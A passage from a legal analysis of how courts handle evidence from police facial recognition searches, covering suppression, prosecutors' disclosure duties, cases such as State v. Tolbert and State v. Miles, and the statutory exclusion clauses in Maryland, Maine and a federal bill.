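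On attenuation, the five days between the match and the discovery of the pistol should count for little. Time mattered in *Wong Sun* because a man who has gone home can decide freely whether to confess, but finding a pistol under a bed involves no such choice. Prosecutors would point to the search warrant as an intervening event. The warrant in *Strieff* was older than the unlawful stop and had nothing to do with it, whereas the one in Cole's case exists only because of the match. The third factor is how deliberate the violation was. An analyst who knew she needed an order and skipped it acted on purpose, which favours exclusion. If she had an order but mistyped its number into a search for a different case, a judge might well call it carelessness and admit the pistol. The officers who searched the apartment could also plead good faith, because they had a warrant.

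Cole would probably lose if the detective had checked his name on Monday and found a warrant for an unpaid traffic fine. Police could then have arrested him in the street that evening. If the pistol had been in his waistband, the case would closely resemble *Strieff*, with the face search in place of the unlawful stop. Prosecutors would only have to persuade the judge that the analyst's breach was not flagrant and that such searches were not routine.

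Even if Cole wins on all of this, he could still be convicted of the robbery. Prosecutors could not use the pistol or the pharmacist's choice from the photographs, but under *Crews* she could probably still identify him in court from her memory of the robbery. The defence would argue that she now remembers the photograph instead. Courts often reject that argument when the witness had a good view, and Law360's *Conn. Justices OK In-Court ID After Tainted Police Photo Array* (2026) reports that Connecticut's highest court rejected it in a murder case in May 2026.

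The prosecution also has the video. Cole has to sit in the courtroom, and if a court cannot suppress a defendant's face as evidence, the jurors can compare it with the robber's. If the police broke the face search law, they would therefore lose the gun charge and find the robbery harder to prove. They would lose the whole case only if the robber had worn a mask and nobody could recognise him.

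## Whether defendants learn that AI was used

Cole cannot make any of these arguments unless his lawyer knows about Monday's face search. The police file could easily begin on Wednesday, when the pharmacist picked his photograph. His lawyer would then see a witness, a search warrant and a pistol, and might never ask how Cole's picture ended up among the six.

Police seldom volunteer that they used AI. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported on records from police departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years in which police had used facial recognition. The reporters read the arrest reports and interviewed people who had been arrested. They found that the authorities "routinely failed to inform defendants" about the software, according to a passage quoted in the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The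 reporters could study only departments that gave them records, and departments that refused may tell defendants even less.

### How a search drops out of the file

Some investigators deliberately hide a source through parallel construction, which means rebuilding the case from a second source. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed agents tips from wiretaps and intelligence intercepts, and told them to leave the unit out of their reports and testimony. An agent who knew that a truck was carrying drugs could ask state police to find a traffic violation, stop the truck and bring a drug-sniffing dog. The case file would then say that police found the drugs by chance during a traffic stop.

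Prosecutors can make such a stop look like an independent source, but it fails the *Murray* test because the tip was the only reason anyone stopped the truck. If the tip was unlawful, the drugs are derived evidence, but the judge cannot know that unless someone reveals the tip.

Police can leave a face search out of their reports without staging anything. They normally ask a person to confirm the match, and the detective can then truthfully write that a witness identified the suspect. She may omit the software because she regards it only as a way to find evidence. The effect on the defendant is the same as in parallel construction, but the omission is harder to punish because it can happen without any intent to deceive. The confirmation may also be unreliable. The ACLU cites research in which people made errors about half the time when deciding which faces on a software's list matched the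 picture.

The search may also have taken place at another agency. Police in north-east Ohio can send pictures to a fusion center, an office that pools information for many forces. According to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, the center ran 975 face searches for 158 agencies in nearly six months under Cuyahoga County's contract with Clearview AI, and officials refused to name the agencies. Cleveland's public safety director told the station that the city was not using facial recognition, although one of its homicide detectives had relied on it in 2024. Both could be true if the city runs no searches itself. A defence lawyer therefore has to ask whether the police, or anyone acting for them, ran a face search.

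Sometimes agencies keep no record of the AI's results. In 2020 an analyst at a Minnesota sheriff's office ran a picture of a man stealing a television from a clinic through face recognition software, which returned 20 booking photographs. She ruled some out by eye, gave investigators the name of Gerald Archambault and did not keep the results. His lawyers learned of the search, and in 2024 a judge barred evidence about it because the method was unreliable. The charge stood because someone had also named Archambault in a separate tip.

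### State v. Tolbert

A murder case in Cleveland shows what can happen when a defendant learns that AI was used. On 14 February 2024, street cameras recorded a man in a dark Adidas tracksuit coming up behind Blake Story and shooting him twice. Story walked away, and paramedics found his body the next day. According to *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), the gunman had first appeared near an apartment building at 403 East 152nd Street, so detectives watched that area on live cameras.

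On 20 February detectives saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk go to a nearby shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the fusion center, which ran them through Clearview AI and replied that Qeyeon Tolbert was a likely match. Detectives learned that Tolbert was on parole and, they said, registered at Apartment 1 of the building they were watching.

Detective Michael Legg applied for a search warrant the same day. In paragraph 20 of his affidavit, or sworn statement, he wrote that "utilizing the Fusion center" police had "received an identification" of the suspect. He did not mention that the identification came from facial recognition, that the search had returned at least eight photographs, or that the center had called Tolbert only a likely match.

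Legg also left out a disclaimer on the center's report. It required investigators to treat the results as leads, verify them independently, keep them out of "any court filing" and not share the report outside their own agency. A detective who followed that last instruction exactly would hide the search from both the judge and the defence.

The judge signed the warrant. Officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit in the apartment and arrested Tolbert. A grand jury charged him with aggravated murder and other crimes.

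The prosecutor eventually disclosed the search to the defence. One of Tolbert's lawyers, Brian Fallon, told News 5 Cleveland that he saw the disclaimer when he "finally" got the results from the prosecutor's office. He and his colleague moved to suppress the evidence in November 2024, and Judge Richard McMonagle held a hearing on 9 January 2025. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reported that McMonagle likened the match to an anonymous informant's tip, which is not enough for a warrant by itself. He suppressed everything officers had found in the apartment. The Record's *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence* reported that prosecutors said they could not convict Tolbert without it.

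McMonagle had explained his order in one paragraph from the bench. He did not say whether Legg had been dishonest or whether the rest of the affidavit justified the search. In February an appeals court declined to make him issue findings, according to Law360's *Court Won’t Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (2025). On 25 September the appeals court reversed the order because it lacked those findings, and sent the case back.

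The trial court suppressed the evidence again, and prosecutors appealed again. In April 2026, the ACLU, NACDL and the Innocence Project filed a brief supporting Tolbert. Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026) reported in June that the ruling was still pending, so prosecutors still could not show a jury the pistol more than two years after the killing.

### Lies, omissions and hidden inferences

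Judges normally presume that a warrant affidavit is honest. A defendant challenging one under *Franks* gets a hearing only if he makes a substantial showing that the officer lied or was reckless. At the hearing, he must prove this on the balance of probabilities. In Ohio, recklessness means that the officer had serious doubts about what he swore. If the defendant succeeds, the judge sets the false statement aside and decides whether the remaining facts amount to probable cause. If they do, the warrant still stands.

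When facts are omitted, the judge usually adds them instead of deleting anything. Tolbert's case may depend on whether the court treats paragraph 20 as false or incomplete.

If the judge deletes the whole paragraph, the affidavit no longer contains Tolbert's parole address, and nothing in it points to Apartment 1. The remaining facts link a man who looked like the gunman to a three-storey building with several apartments. The state argues that the front door the man used opens only into Apartment 1, but Legg explained that in a report dated the day after he applied for the warrant.

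If the judge instead corrects the paragraph, the affidavit becomes quite strong. It would state that software had produced at least eight faces, that the fusion center thought one of them a likely match, and that this man was on parole to the building the police were watching. Suppose all eight candidates were wrong and were drawn at random from the two million people of greater Cleveland. If 20 people live in the building, the chance that any of the eight lives there is about 1 in 12,500. The address is therefore much stronger evidence than the face match that Tolbert was the man in the shop.

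The ACLU argues that a judge who knew the truth about the search would have found no probable cause. That seems wrong if Legg had the address right, because the address would corroborate the match. A federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that officers may not arrest anyone on an uncorroborated match, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Tolbert's lawyers have better objections. They say a state database did not list him at Apartment 1, and cameras showed the suspect entering and leaving a different building, number 363, on the night of the killing. Legg mentioned neither point in the affidavit.

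Ohio also has a rule about undisclosed inferences, from *State v. Castagnola* (2015). A suspect had said that he looked up a victim's address in court records. The detective concluded that he had done so online from his computer, but presented this to the magistrate as fact. Officers searched the computer and found child sexual abuse images. The Ohio Supreme Court suppressed them because the magistrate, not the detective, should have decided whether the conclusion was sound. Judges now ask how directly the hidden inference bears on probable cause and how complicated the reasoning behind it is. An identification is a complicated inference when it rests on a blurred still, a list of candidates and an analyst's opinion.

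A warrant can fail even if the detective's inference is correct. If he hid the inference deliberately or with conscious indifference, the judge must suppress the evidence without asking whether the other facts were enough. If he was only negligent, the judge replaces the inference with the facts behind it and reconsiders the warrant. The negligence rule would probably help Ohio prosecutors, but the rule for deliberate or indifferent concealment would not relieve them of any burden. Calabrese, writing for the appeals court, told the trial judge to decide the inference question as well as the *Franks* question.

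No court has found that the Clearview search itself broke the law. If Tolbert wins, it will be because police misled a judge about the search. A win could teach detectives to be candid, since Legg would probably have got his warrant if he had told the truth, and prosecutors may have lost a murder case because he hid the search.

But a detective could also learn to leave the search out of the affidavit. Legg exposed it by mentioning the fusion center. Another detective with the same match could ask the parole office who was registered in the building, compare Tolbert's photograph with the video and put only those steps in the affidavit. Every sentence would be true, and if those steps established probable cause, the warrant would survive the *Franks* test, because including the search would not have changed the result. Only a duty to tell the defence about the search could bring it to light.

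### What prosecutors must hand over

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Constitution requires prosecutors, at a minimum, to disclose evidence that favours the defendant and matters to the verdict or sentence. Withholding it is a violation even if done in good faith. The duty includes evidence that would make a prosecution witness less believable. A list on which the software ranked seven other people above the defendant could qualify. But prosecutors decide for themselves what in their files meets the test, and one who thinks the software only prompted the investigation may honestly see nothing favourable in the list.

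A New Jersey appeals court went further in *State v. Arteaga*, a 2023 robbery case. Detectives had found a picture of Francisco Arteaga through a face search, and the trial judge had refused to give his lawyers records about the technology. Judge Mawla's opinion for the appeals court reversed that ruling and ordered prosecutors to produce all 13 items the defence had requested, from the software's name to its source code. The defence had supported its request with an expert's statement that nobody could replicate the result without more information.

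The state's supreme court reconsidered that list on 24 June 2026, in a case that began when someone shot Ahmad McPherson dead in Jersey City in June 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched street video, picked out a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave police the man's Instagram name. An officer ran the profile picture through facial recognition and recorded a "positive match" for Tybear Miles. Miles ranked eighth of ten results in one search, and pictures of him took the top five places in another. His sister and a former girlfriend later recognised him in video from about 90 minutes before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

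Prosecutors said they would not use the software at trial, and that the informant would have led police to Miles anyway. Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, writing for a unanimous court, replied that the defence was entitled to examine the search all the same. He gave three reasons. The records could help Miles challenge the people who had identified him, criticise the investigation and suggest that someone else on the list was guilty. But Fasciale rejected a fixed list of 13 items for every case:

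| Records | Duty in *Miles* |
|---|---|
| Name, maker and version of the software, with published error rates | Must hand over |
| Analyst's report, name and training, and information about the database | Must hand over |
| Picture searched, edited copies, candidates and scores | Must hand over, including whatever prosecutors had held back |
| Source code and other trade secrets | Only if the defence shows a particular need |

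Prosecutors must show good cause to protect a trade secret, and the defence must then explain why it needs the material. Judges consider whether an expert supports the request, how specific it is, and whether a court order could keep the material confidential. Miles's lawyer said he was not sure the source code would help.

Source code would rarely help a defendant who wants evidence excluded, either. He needs to know who searched which picture in which database, when, and with whose permission, to show whether anyone broke a legal limit. The records in the table's first three rows contain most of this information. If a state had banned Clearview, the name of the software could be enough. If a state required a court order for each search, the defence would also need the order, and could argue that it is part of how the police used the software.

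EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) reports that the state must now disclose any use of facial recognition in a criminal case. This is a generous reading by EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief for the defence side, because Fasciale wrote that the basic information would be the minimum "in most cases" and that the rest depends on the facts. Miles and Arteaga also already knew about the searches in their cases. Prosecutors had given Miles the officer's report mentioning facial recognition, the Instagram picture and the list of candidates, according to the State of New Jersey's *Appellant’s Response to Amicus Brief* (2026). The rulings settle how much a defendant may see once he asks, but do less for a defendant who doesn't know that facial recognition was used.

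They also rely partly on a state rule that opens most of the prosecution's file to the defence. Defendants in many other courts, including the federal courts, get less access. Most defendants plead guilty, and in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose, before a guilty plea, evidence that merely undermines their witnesses. A defendant like Cole might therefore accept a plea bargain without learning that software had put his picture in front of the pharmacist.

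Even prosecutors who are willing to disclose records can hand over only what they can find. In Miles's case, the state police searched their system and found no record of any request. The public defender's office said it was "very unclear" where the two sets of results had come from.

### Four days over the limit

In New York, prosecutors generally cannot declare themselves ready for trial until they certify that they have disclosed their evidence, and the speedy-trial clock runs until they do. This rule ended the case against Zuhdi A., whom police had identified through a fire marshal's unauthorised Clearview search after an incident at a protest in April 2024.

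The ruling reprinted by FindLaw describes how the search nearly stayed hidden. The marshal emailed a police detective high-school graduation pictures of someone who resembled the man on a wanted notice. The detective found a name and driving-licence number, and the marshal replied "Bingo." The detective had these emails from the start, but prosecutors did not realise that the fire department held relevant records until defence lawyers prompted them. Prosecutors had made their first disclosures 126 days after Zuhdi A.'s first court appearance, although the law allowed 35 days, plus a 30-day extension.

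Judge Valentina Morales held that the marshal had acted as a police officer, so prosecutors were responsible for getting the fire department's records. They subpoenaed the records but never asked the court to enforce the subpoena, and the department returned seven pages nearly five months later. Police had also lengthened or shortened the man's neck in the photograph they showed the complainant, and prosecutors could not adequately explain why. Morales counted 187 days of delay against a limit of 183 and dismissed the case in June 2025.

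Morales dismissed the case over late and missing records, including medical and police disciplinary files unrelated to AI, although Internet Cases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* attributes the result partly to the unauthorised search. She was plainly troubled by the search, but she wrote that each category of missing material was enough by itself to invalidate the prosecutors' certificates. If prosecutors had disclosed the records promptly, the case could have continued despite the search and the altered photograph.

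Still, she acted on a breach of police policy, which the exclusionary rule probably would not have allowed. The disclosure rules did not require the defence to prove that the search was unlawful or that the identification derived from it. New York's legislature loosened those rules in 2025, after prosecutors complained that judges were dismissing cases over minor omissions, so such dismissals may now be harder to win.

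The penalty fell on prosecutors, and neither the marshal nor his department lost anything by ignoring the subpoena. The Legal Aid Society, which had represented the defendant, had to sue the fire department for its facial recognition records, a suit it announced that July (Legal Aid Society, 2025). But prosecutors can respond to such a loss more easily than to most suppression rulings, by refusing to file a case until the detective has answered in writing whether anyone ran a face search.

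### The price of saying nothing

Requiring police to disclose their use of AI makes courts more likely to exclude evidence. In the illustrative figures used earlier, one defendant in five learns of a prohibited search, and courts suppress the evidence from 1.5% of such searches. If a disclosure law raised the share who learn to three in five, the suppression rate would triple to 4.5%. Few other changes to the law could raise the rate as much, but a disclosure law works only if police obey it, and an agency that has made a prohibited search has a reason not to disclose it.

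With the same figures, a defendant who knows about a prohibited search has a 25% chance of getting the evidence suppressed, because he has an even chance of proving a breach and then an even chance of defeating the exceptions. If the agency doesn't disclose the search and he finds out anyway one time in five, its risk of losing the evidence falls to 5%, so it is much better off staying silent. Even if judges suppressed the evidence every time they caught an agency hiding a search, a silent agency would lose it only 20% of the time, compared with 25% if it disclosed the search.

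A disclosure duty therefore needs either a penalty larger than the loss of the evidence or a better than one-in-four chance of catching agencies that stay silent. Dismissal is a larger penalty, because prosecutors also lose the evidence that police gathered lawfully. But it can free a guilty defendant over a search that broke no law, and a judge in a murder case will look hard for a reason to avoid it. A judge who believes an officer's perjury will not impose the penalty either.

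Improving detection is more promising. Some bills would require agencies to notify defendants and log their searches. A log lets someone outside the case check whether defendants were told. An auditor could take 100 of the 975 searches under Cuyahoga County's contract, find the prosecutions that followed and ask the defence lawyers whether they had heard about the software. The auditor would need a case number for each search and the names of the 158 agencies that officials have refused to identify.

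## Laws that write exclusion into limits on AI

Even if a defendant proves that a facial recognition search broke a statute, the judge may admit the evidence. Judges seldom exclude evidence over a breach of ordinary legislation unless the legislature has told them to, and most limits on police use of AI are ordinary legislation. Those limits therefore depend on statutory exclusion, in which the law itself bans the use of evidence obtained in violation of it.

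### Why breaking a statute is not enough

In February 2003 two officers in Portsmouth, Virginia, stopped David Lee Moore for driving on a suspended licence. Under Virginia law they should have given him a summons, but they arrested him, searched him and found 16 grams of crack cocaine. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the cocaine as evidence, and no justice dissented. The officers had probable cause, which made the arrest constitutional, and Justice Scalia wrote that the Fourth Amendment's role is not to enforce state law.

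Scalia also thought that exclusion would override Virginia's choice to protect drivers more than the Constitution requires without excluding evidence when officers ignored the extra protection. If federal courts excluded evidence for every breach of such rules, he reasoned, states that opposed exclusion would have to repeal the rules. The U.S. Department of Justice noted in its brief that Virginia does not exclude evidence for breaches of state law "absent statutory direction." A legislature can direct courts to exclude evidence, but if it forbids face searches without mentioning evidence, federal judges will treat the omission as deliberate.

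The U.S. Supreme Court had reached a similar result about a treaty two years before *Moore*, in *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006). Oregon police arrested Moises Sanchez-Llamas, a Mexican citizen, after a gunfight. They read him his rights but never told him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified, as the treaty required. He made incriminating statements and was sentenced to more than 20 years in prison. The Court refused to suppress the statements. The treaty did not specify a remedy, and the majority found it implausible that the countries that signed it had meant to require suppression, a remedy that nearly all of them reject in their own courts.

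Sanchez-Llamas relied on older cases in which the justices excluded evidence because officers broke a federal statute. The majority replied that those decisions rested on the Court's power to supervise federal courts, and that it has no such power over state courts. It added that the statutes in those cases protected interests close to those behind the Fourth and Fifth Amendments. A defence lawyer could argue that a face search law protects similar interests, but she would have to persuade each state's judges separately.

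Few legislatures have written an exclusion rule into their limits on AI. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted fifteen states that limited police use of the technology by the end of 2024. He compared their laws on matters such as warrants, serious-crime limits, notice to defendants and arrests based on a match alone, but not on what happens to evidence obtained in breach. Massachusetts is typical. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 220*, police usually need a court order to run a face search, but the section has no exclusion clause. It lets police receive evidence derived from someone else's face search if no public official knowingly solicited the search in breach of the rules. A defendant could argue that courts may not hear evidence that police may not receive, but a judge could easily answer that receiving evidence and admitting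 it in court are different matters.

### The wiretap law of 1968

Congress wrote the model for such clauses in its 1968 wiretapping law. Under that law, investigators need a judge's order to listen to a phone call or bug a room. They must show probable cause of a listed crime and explain why ordinary methods have failed or would fail. Section 2515 bars the contents of an unlawful interception, and evidence derived from them, from any trial, hearing or other proceeding before a court, grand jury, agency or legislative committee.

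The proceedings that a statute lists can decide whether its protection applies. In *Gelbard v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court relied on section 2515 to let witnesses refuse to answer a grand jury's questions based on illegal wiretaps. Two years later, in *Calandra*, it denied a witness the same protection after an unlawful search. The difference was that Congress had named grand juries in the wiretap law.

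Not every breach of the law leads to exclusion. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court suppressed evidence from a wiretap on a suspected drug dealer because the attorney general's executive assistant had approved the application. Congress had given that power only to the attorney general and to assistant attorneys general whom he chose. The Court held that exclusion follows when officials break a requirement that "directly and substantially" serves Congress's aim of reserving wiretaps for cases that clearly call for them. In *United States v. Chavez*, decided the same day, the attorney general had approved the wiretap himself but the paperwork named someone else as the approving official, and the Court did not suppress the evidence. Under the same test, a facial recognition search without the required court order would lead to exclusion, but a search with an order that had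 a mistyped case number would not.

The executive assistant had approved many other applications, so this one ruling against a central office endangered the prosecutions of several hundred people.

In 1986 Congress extended the wiretap law to electronic communications but did not add them to section 2515, the law's exclusion rule. If police illegally intercept a suspect's calls and text messages from the same phone, the law keeps the calls out of court but not the texts. To exclude the texts, the defendant would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment. Kerr's case for adding exclusion to surveillance statutes began with this gap. An AI statute could easily have a similar gap if its drafters named one technology, such as face matching, and police switched to software that recognises people by their walk or clothes.

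Judges also disagree about whether the good-faith exception applies to wiretaps, because the 1968 wiretap law does not mention it and *Leon* came sixteen years later. In 1994 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit applied it where a judge had failed to sign the wiretap order. In 2007 the Sixth Circuit refused to apply it to an application that gave a misleading account of other methods the investigators had tried. It reasoned that in *Leon* the Supreme Court had weighed the costs and benefits of a judge-made rule, whereas Congress had already weighed them for wiretaps and written no exception. Supporters of the exception rely on a 1968 Senate report in which the committee disclaimed any intent to extend suppression beyond the search law of the time. That argument is weaker, since search law in 1968 had no good-faith exception, but it has persuaded several courts. Drafters who want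 to rule out the exception should do so in the text of the law.

### Whether police obey the wiretap law

Prosecutors and judges must report every wiretap, and prosecutors must include the number of motions to suppress and how many succeeded. Even so, nobody has shown how much of the compliance is due to excluding evidence, because an illegal wiretap is also a felony and grounds for a damages suit. Judges have refused only a few dozen applications out of tens of thousands since 1968, perhaps because prosecutors prepare them carefully or because judges approve nearly anything.

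Wiretapping in one California county suggests that the threat of exclusion influences prosecutors more than investigators. USA Today and The Desert Sun reported in 2015 that a single judge in Riverside County had approved more than 600 wiretaps the year before, far more than any other judge in the country. The district attorney had left approval of the applications to his deputies, roughly the mistake in *Giordano*. Justice Department lawyers doubted that the wiretaps would survive a challenge and were reluctant to use them in federal court. Federal drug agents, who could get most of what they wanted without a trial, kept using them to find shipments of drugs and cash.

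Police can also respond to a strict law by using a method it does not cover. American judges approved about 2,400 wiretaps in 2020, and Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants that year. Wiretaps take far more staff time, so the strict rules on wiretaps explain only part of the difference.

### Maryland

Maryland has gone furthest in applying exclusion to AI. The Maryland General Assembly's *Chapter 808* (2024), which took effect that October, lets police run face searches only for listed crimes, including violent crimes, human trafficking, stalking and some weapons offences. They may not search live video or sketches, or identify people at a protest without reasonable suspicion of a crime. They may compare pictures only with driving-licence and arrest photographs, unless the agency has an agreement with the owner of another database about how that database's images are collected.

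Section 2-503(c) bars prosecutors from introducing a match generated in violation of the section, or any evidence derived from it, "for any purpose" in a criminal or juvenile case. The next paragraph makes an exception for breaches of the rules in subsection (a)(1), such as the list of crimes. In those cases, derived evidence may come in under "a legally valid exception to the exclusionary rule," but only for a purpose described in section 2-502. That section allows face matches to help establish probable cause or identity when police apply for a warrant and at a preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether a case should go on, but not at trial.

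Suppose a Baltimore detective runs a face search on a man who stole a parcel from a porch. The search is unlawful because theft is not on Maryland's list of crimes for which police may run one. A neighbour then picks the man from a set of photographs, a judge issues a search warrant, and police find the parcel and an illegal pistol in his apartment. If an ordinary exception applied, the detective could have used the neighbour's identification to get the warrant. But on a literal reading of the law, the jury could not see the pistol even if the prosecution proved an exception. On that reading, Maryland's rule would be stricter at trial than the constitutional one.

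The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024) describes it the same way: a valid exception would let the evidence in for the purposes listed for matches. The department also thought the bill might reduce the number of criminal cases brought, though not by enough to matter to the state's finances.

Prosecutors have three answers. First, evidence that police also found lawfully is arguably not derived from the match, so the clause would not cover it. Second, it would be odd to let the neighbour's choice support a warrant and then keep from the jury whatever police found with the warrant. Third, the clause ends with a warning that nothing in it allows the *match* to be used at trial, which would hardly be necessary if legislators had thought the exceptions did not apply at trial. The wording favours defendants, but a judge deciding whether to exclude a murder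 weapon is likely to find the second answer attractive.

Whether exceptions are available does not depend on how serious the breach is. An analyst who identifies a peaceful protester breaks subsection (a)(1), so the exceptions remain available for a later warrant, but one who searches for a murderer in the wrong database breaks subsection (a)(2), which allows no exceptions.

The clause also covers only matches generated in violation of section 2-503, so it leaves out several ways of misusing a lawful match. Before a witness looks at the photographs, police may not tell her that software picked the suspect, but if they do, the violation happens after the match is generated. The same is probably true if they act on a match before a trained person has verified it. The analysts noticed that this verification rule took effect in October 2024, although the state had until June 2026 to create the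 training. The rule against relying on a match alone for probable cause and the duty to tell the defence are in another section. Robert Williams was arrested in Detroit because of what detectives did with a match, and the Maryland clause would do little about a similar mistake.

It also does not bind federal prosecutors, since it limits only what "the State" may introduce. Federal courts generally admit evidence that officers obtained by violating only state law. If the parcel thief has a felony conviction, possessing the pistol is also a federal crime, and the detective could take the case to the US attorney. *Elkins* ended the silver platter doctrine for unconstitutional searches, but a state legislature cannot make federal courts exclude evidence obtained in breach of its own statutes.

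Maryland attached other duties to the clause. Prosecutors must disclose each system and database used, and every result that led to further investigation. Agencies must audit themselves every year and show the audit to the public defender on request, though they may destroy the records after three years. They must also publish annual figures. The Montgomery County Police Department's *MCPD 2025 Facial Recognition Annual Data Report* lists 71 searches, which produced 26 leads, and no unauthorised uses. Nearly all of the searches were for homicides, robberies, rapes and assaults. Two were for drug offences, although the only drug crime on the state's list is importing fentanyl or a similar drug. Those two may have been lawful, since police may also search when a crime poses a substantial and continuing threat to public safety. The report does not give enough detail to check, but because prosecutors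 must disclose the searches, a defence lawyer would at least know to ask.

Legislators can weaken a limit without changing the penalty. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 762* (2026), introduced in February, would let police run face searches on pictures from home security cameras to investigate crimes as minor as trespass on posted land. It would also extend the exceptions to cover breaches of that new rule.

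### Maine

The Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* (2021), section 6001 of the state's public safety laws, bars officials from using face searches or their results except for listed purposes. The main exception is investigating a serious crime when there is probable cause to believe the unknown person in the picture committed it. Police must send the request to the motor vehicle bureau or the State Police, which log it.

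After a breach, the data become inadmissible, the agency must delete them on discovery, anyone harmed can sue for a court order, and the official may face discipline up to dismissal. But the inadmissibility clause is narrower than Maryland's. It covers "facial surveillance data collected or derived" in violation of the section, a phrase the legislature did not define. On any natural reading, that phrase includes a match but not a pistol that the match leads police to find under a suspect's bed. Since prosecutors rarely offer the match itself, the clause may not exclude any evidence they need.

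A defendant's best reply is that the law also requires the data to "be considered unlawfully obtained." A court could read that as requiring it to treat the match like an illegal search, with the usual consequences for derived evidence. The court would still have to decide whether the clause binds courts, because the legislature barred the data from proceedings before any "public official, department, regulatory body or authority" and did not mention judges. Judges probably count as public officials, since the law defines the term as anyone elected or appointed to an office in state or local government. Maine could have avoided the argument by listing courts first, as the federal wiretap law does.

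The deletion rule may even hurt defendants. Once the agency has deleted an unlawful match, the defence may have no record linking the pistol to it. The rule does not apply where another law requires the agency to keep the data, and a court could extend that exception to prosecutors' duty to disclose. Deletion helps people on the candidate list who were never charged more than it helps defendants, although a detective will still remember a name.

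The ban also does not stop officials from "using evidence that has been generated from" a face search related to the investigation of a specific crime. Read broadly, this exception would undo much of the law, because nearly every match police use relates to some crime. A narrower reading fits the rest of the section better, because the exception covers *using* evidence, while the ban also covers *requesting* a search. Under that reading, if a detective in Portland asks a friend in another state's police to run a picture through a forbidden system, the request breaks the law and the match is inadmissible, but if a shop's security company sends her a match she never asked for, she may use it. Massachusetts wrote this distinction into its law, while Maine left judges to infer it.

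Searches unconnected to a crime, such as identifying everyone at a demonstration, clearly remain banned. Police are least likely to need the results of these searches in court.

### No reported motions

No court seems to have ruled, in a reported decision, on a motion under either state's clause. The closest Maryland case is *Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland* (Appellate Court of Maryland, 2025), which concerned a search made before the new law. In February 2023 a man punched a saleswoman in a Rockville phone shop and took about $200. Police identified Johnson by running a frame of the shop's video through facial recognition. Prosecutors knew this almost at once but did not tell his lawyer until a year later, eight days before trial. They produced one three-page email and could not name the software. The judge offered to postpone the trial, but Johnson, who had already spent a year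 in jail, declined, and the jury convicted him.

The appeals court reversed, because a postponement was useless if the state had nothing more to disclose. It did not matter that prosecutors had not shown the jury the match. Judge Nazarian called the search the "fruit-bearing tree" that had led to the surveillance of Johnson's house, the search warrant and the arrest, whereas Justice Dwyer in New York had treated a similar match as a mere trigger for investigation. Nazarian added that if the state had admitted destroying the records, the trial judge could have considered barring the evidence that came from the search. The opinion is not binding precedent, and it depends on disclosure rules, not on any limit on face searches. Berman (2026), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases*, mentions an appellate decision that also excluded a match for reasons other than a breach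 of the search rules, namely late disclosure and an inadequate foundation.

The lack of published rulings does not show that police obey the clause. According to Berman, public reports for 2024 show only 86 searches by six Maryland agencies. If one in ten was prohibited, the illustrative suppression rate of 1.5% would mean one successful motion about every eight years. Even at 7.5%, the rate if every defendant learned of the search, there would be one about every year and a half, probably in a trial court whose rulings nobody publishes.

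For now, each agency's lawyers decide what the clause means. They can assume that the exceptions apply at trial, and no judge has ruled otherwise. Kerr expected exclusion clauses to bring unclear surveillance laws before the courts, but a law that governs fewer than a hundred known searches a year may not be tested there for a long time. The legislature could settle the main question sooner by adding a sentence that says whether the exceptions apply at trial.

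### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Representative Ted Lieu but not enacted, takes much of its structure from the wiretap law. For most face searches, police would need a court order based on probable cause of a serious violent crime, and would have to show that other methods had failed or were likely to fail. Its suppression clause covers the same proceedings as the wiretap law's, from trials and grand juries to those before agencies and legislative committees. The clause would bind both state and federal prosecutors, which would close a gap in Maryland's law.

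The bill goes furthest in its definition of derived evidence, which covers whatever the government "would not have possessed" but for the use of facial recognition. The *Wong Sun* majority refused to adopt so broad a test. The definition also applies "regardless of any claim" that the evidence is attenuated. In Daniel Cole's case, the unpaid traffic fine that might have made the pistol admissible under *Strieff* would no longer help the prosecution. The court might even exclude the pharmacist's in-court identification, since police would not have put Cole in front of her without the search.

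The drafting is flawed on inevitable discovery. After the words about attenuation, the sentence continues "and would inevitably have been discovered or obtained" by other means. Lieu presumably meant that courts should also ignore claims of inevitable discovery. But the sentence can also be read to count evidence as derived only if the government would not have had it without the search *and* would inevitably have found it anyway. No evidence could meet both conditions, so on that reading the clause would exclude no derived evidence. The same words appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Facial Recognition Act of 2022* (2022).

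Better grammar would not fully solve the problem. If a fingerprint would certainly have led police to the pistol, the government would have possessed the pistol without the face search, so it would not count as derived evidence under the bill's own test. To abolish inevitable discovery, a drafter has to define derived evidence as evidence that police *in fact* found through the search, even if they would have found it another way.

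The bill also leaves unclear whether evidence can be admitted when officials acted in good faith. It makes good-faith reliance on a court order or a statute a complete defence to a damages suit but provides no such defence to suppression, which suggests that none exists. The wiretap law has the same structure, but some judges have read a good-faith exception into it.

| Law | Evidence it excludes | Where | Exceptions |
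|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap law (1968) | Unlawfully intercepted calls and conversations, and derived evidence | Any court, grand jury, agency or legislative committee | Attenuation applies; courts disagree about good faith |
| Maryland (2024) | Matches generated unlawfully, and derived evidence | State criminal and juvenile cases | Ordinary ones for warrants and preliminary hearings; none at trial if read literally |
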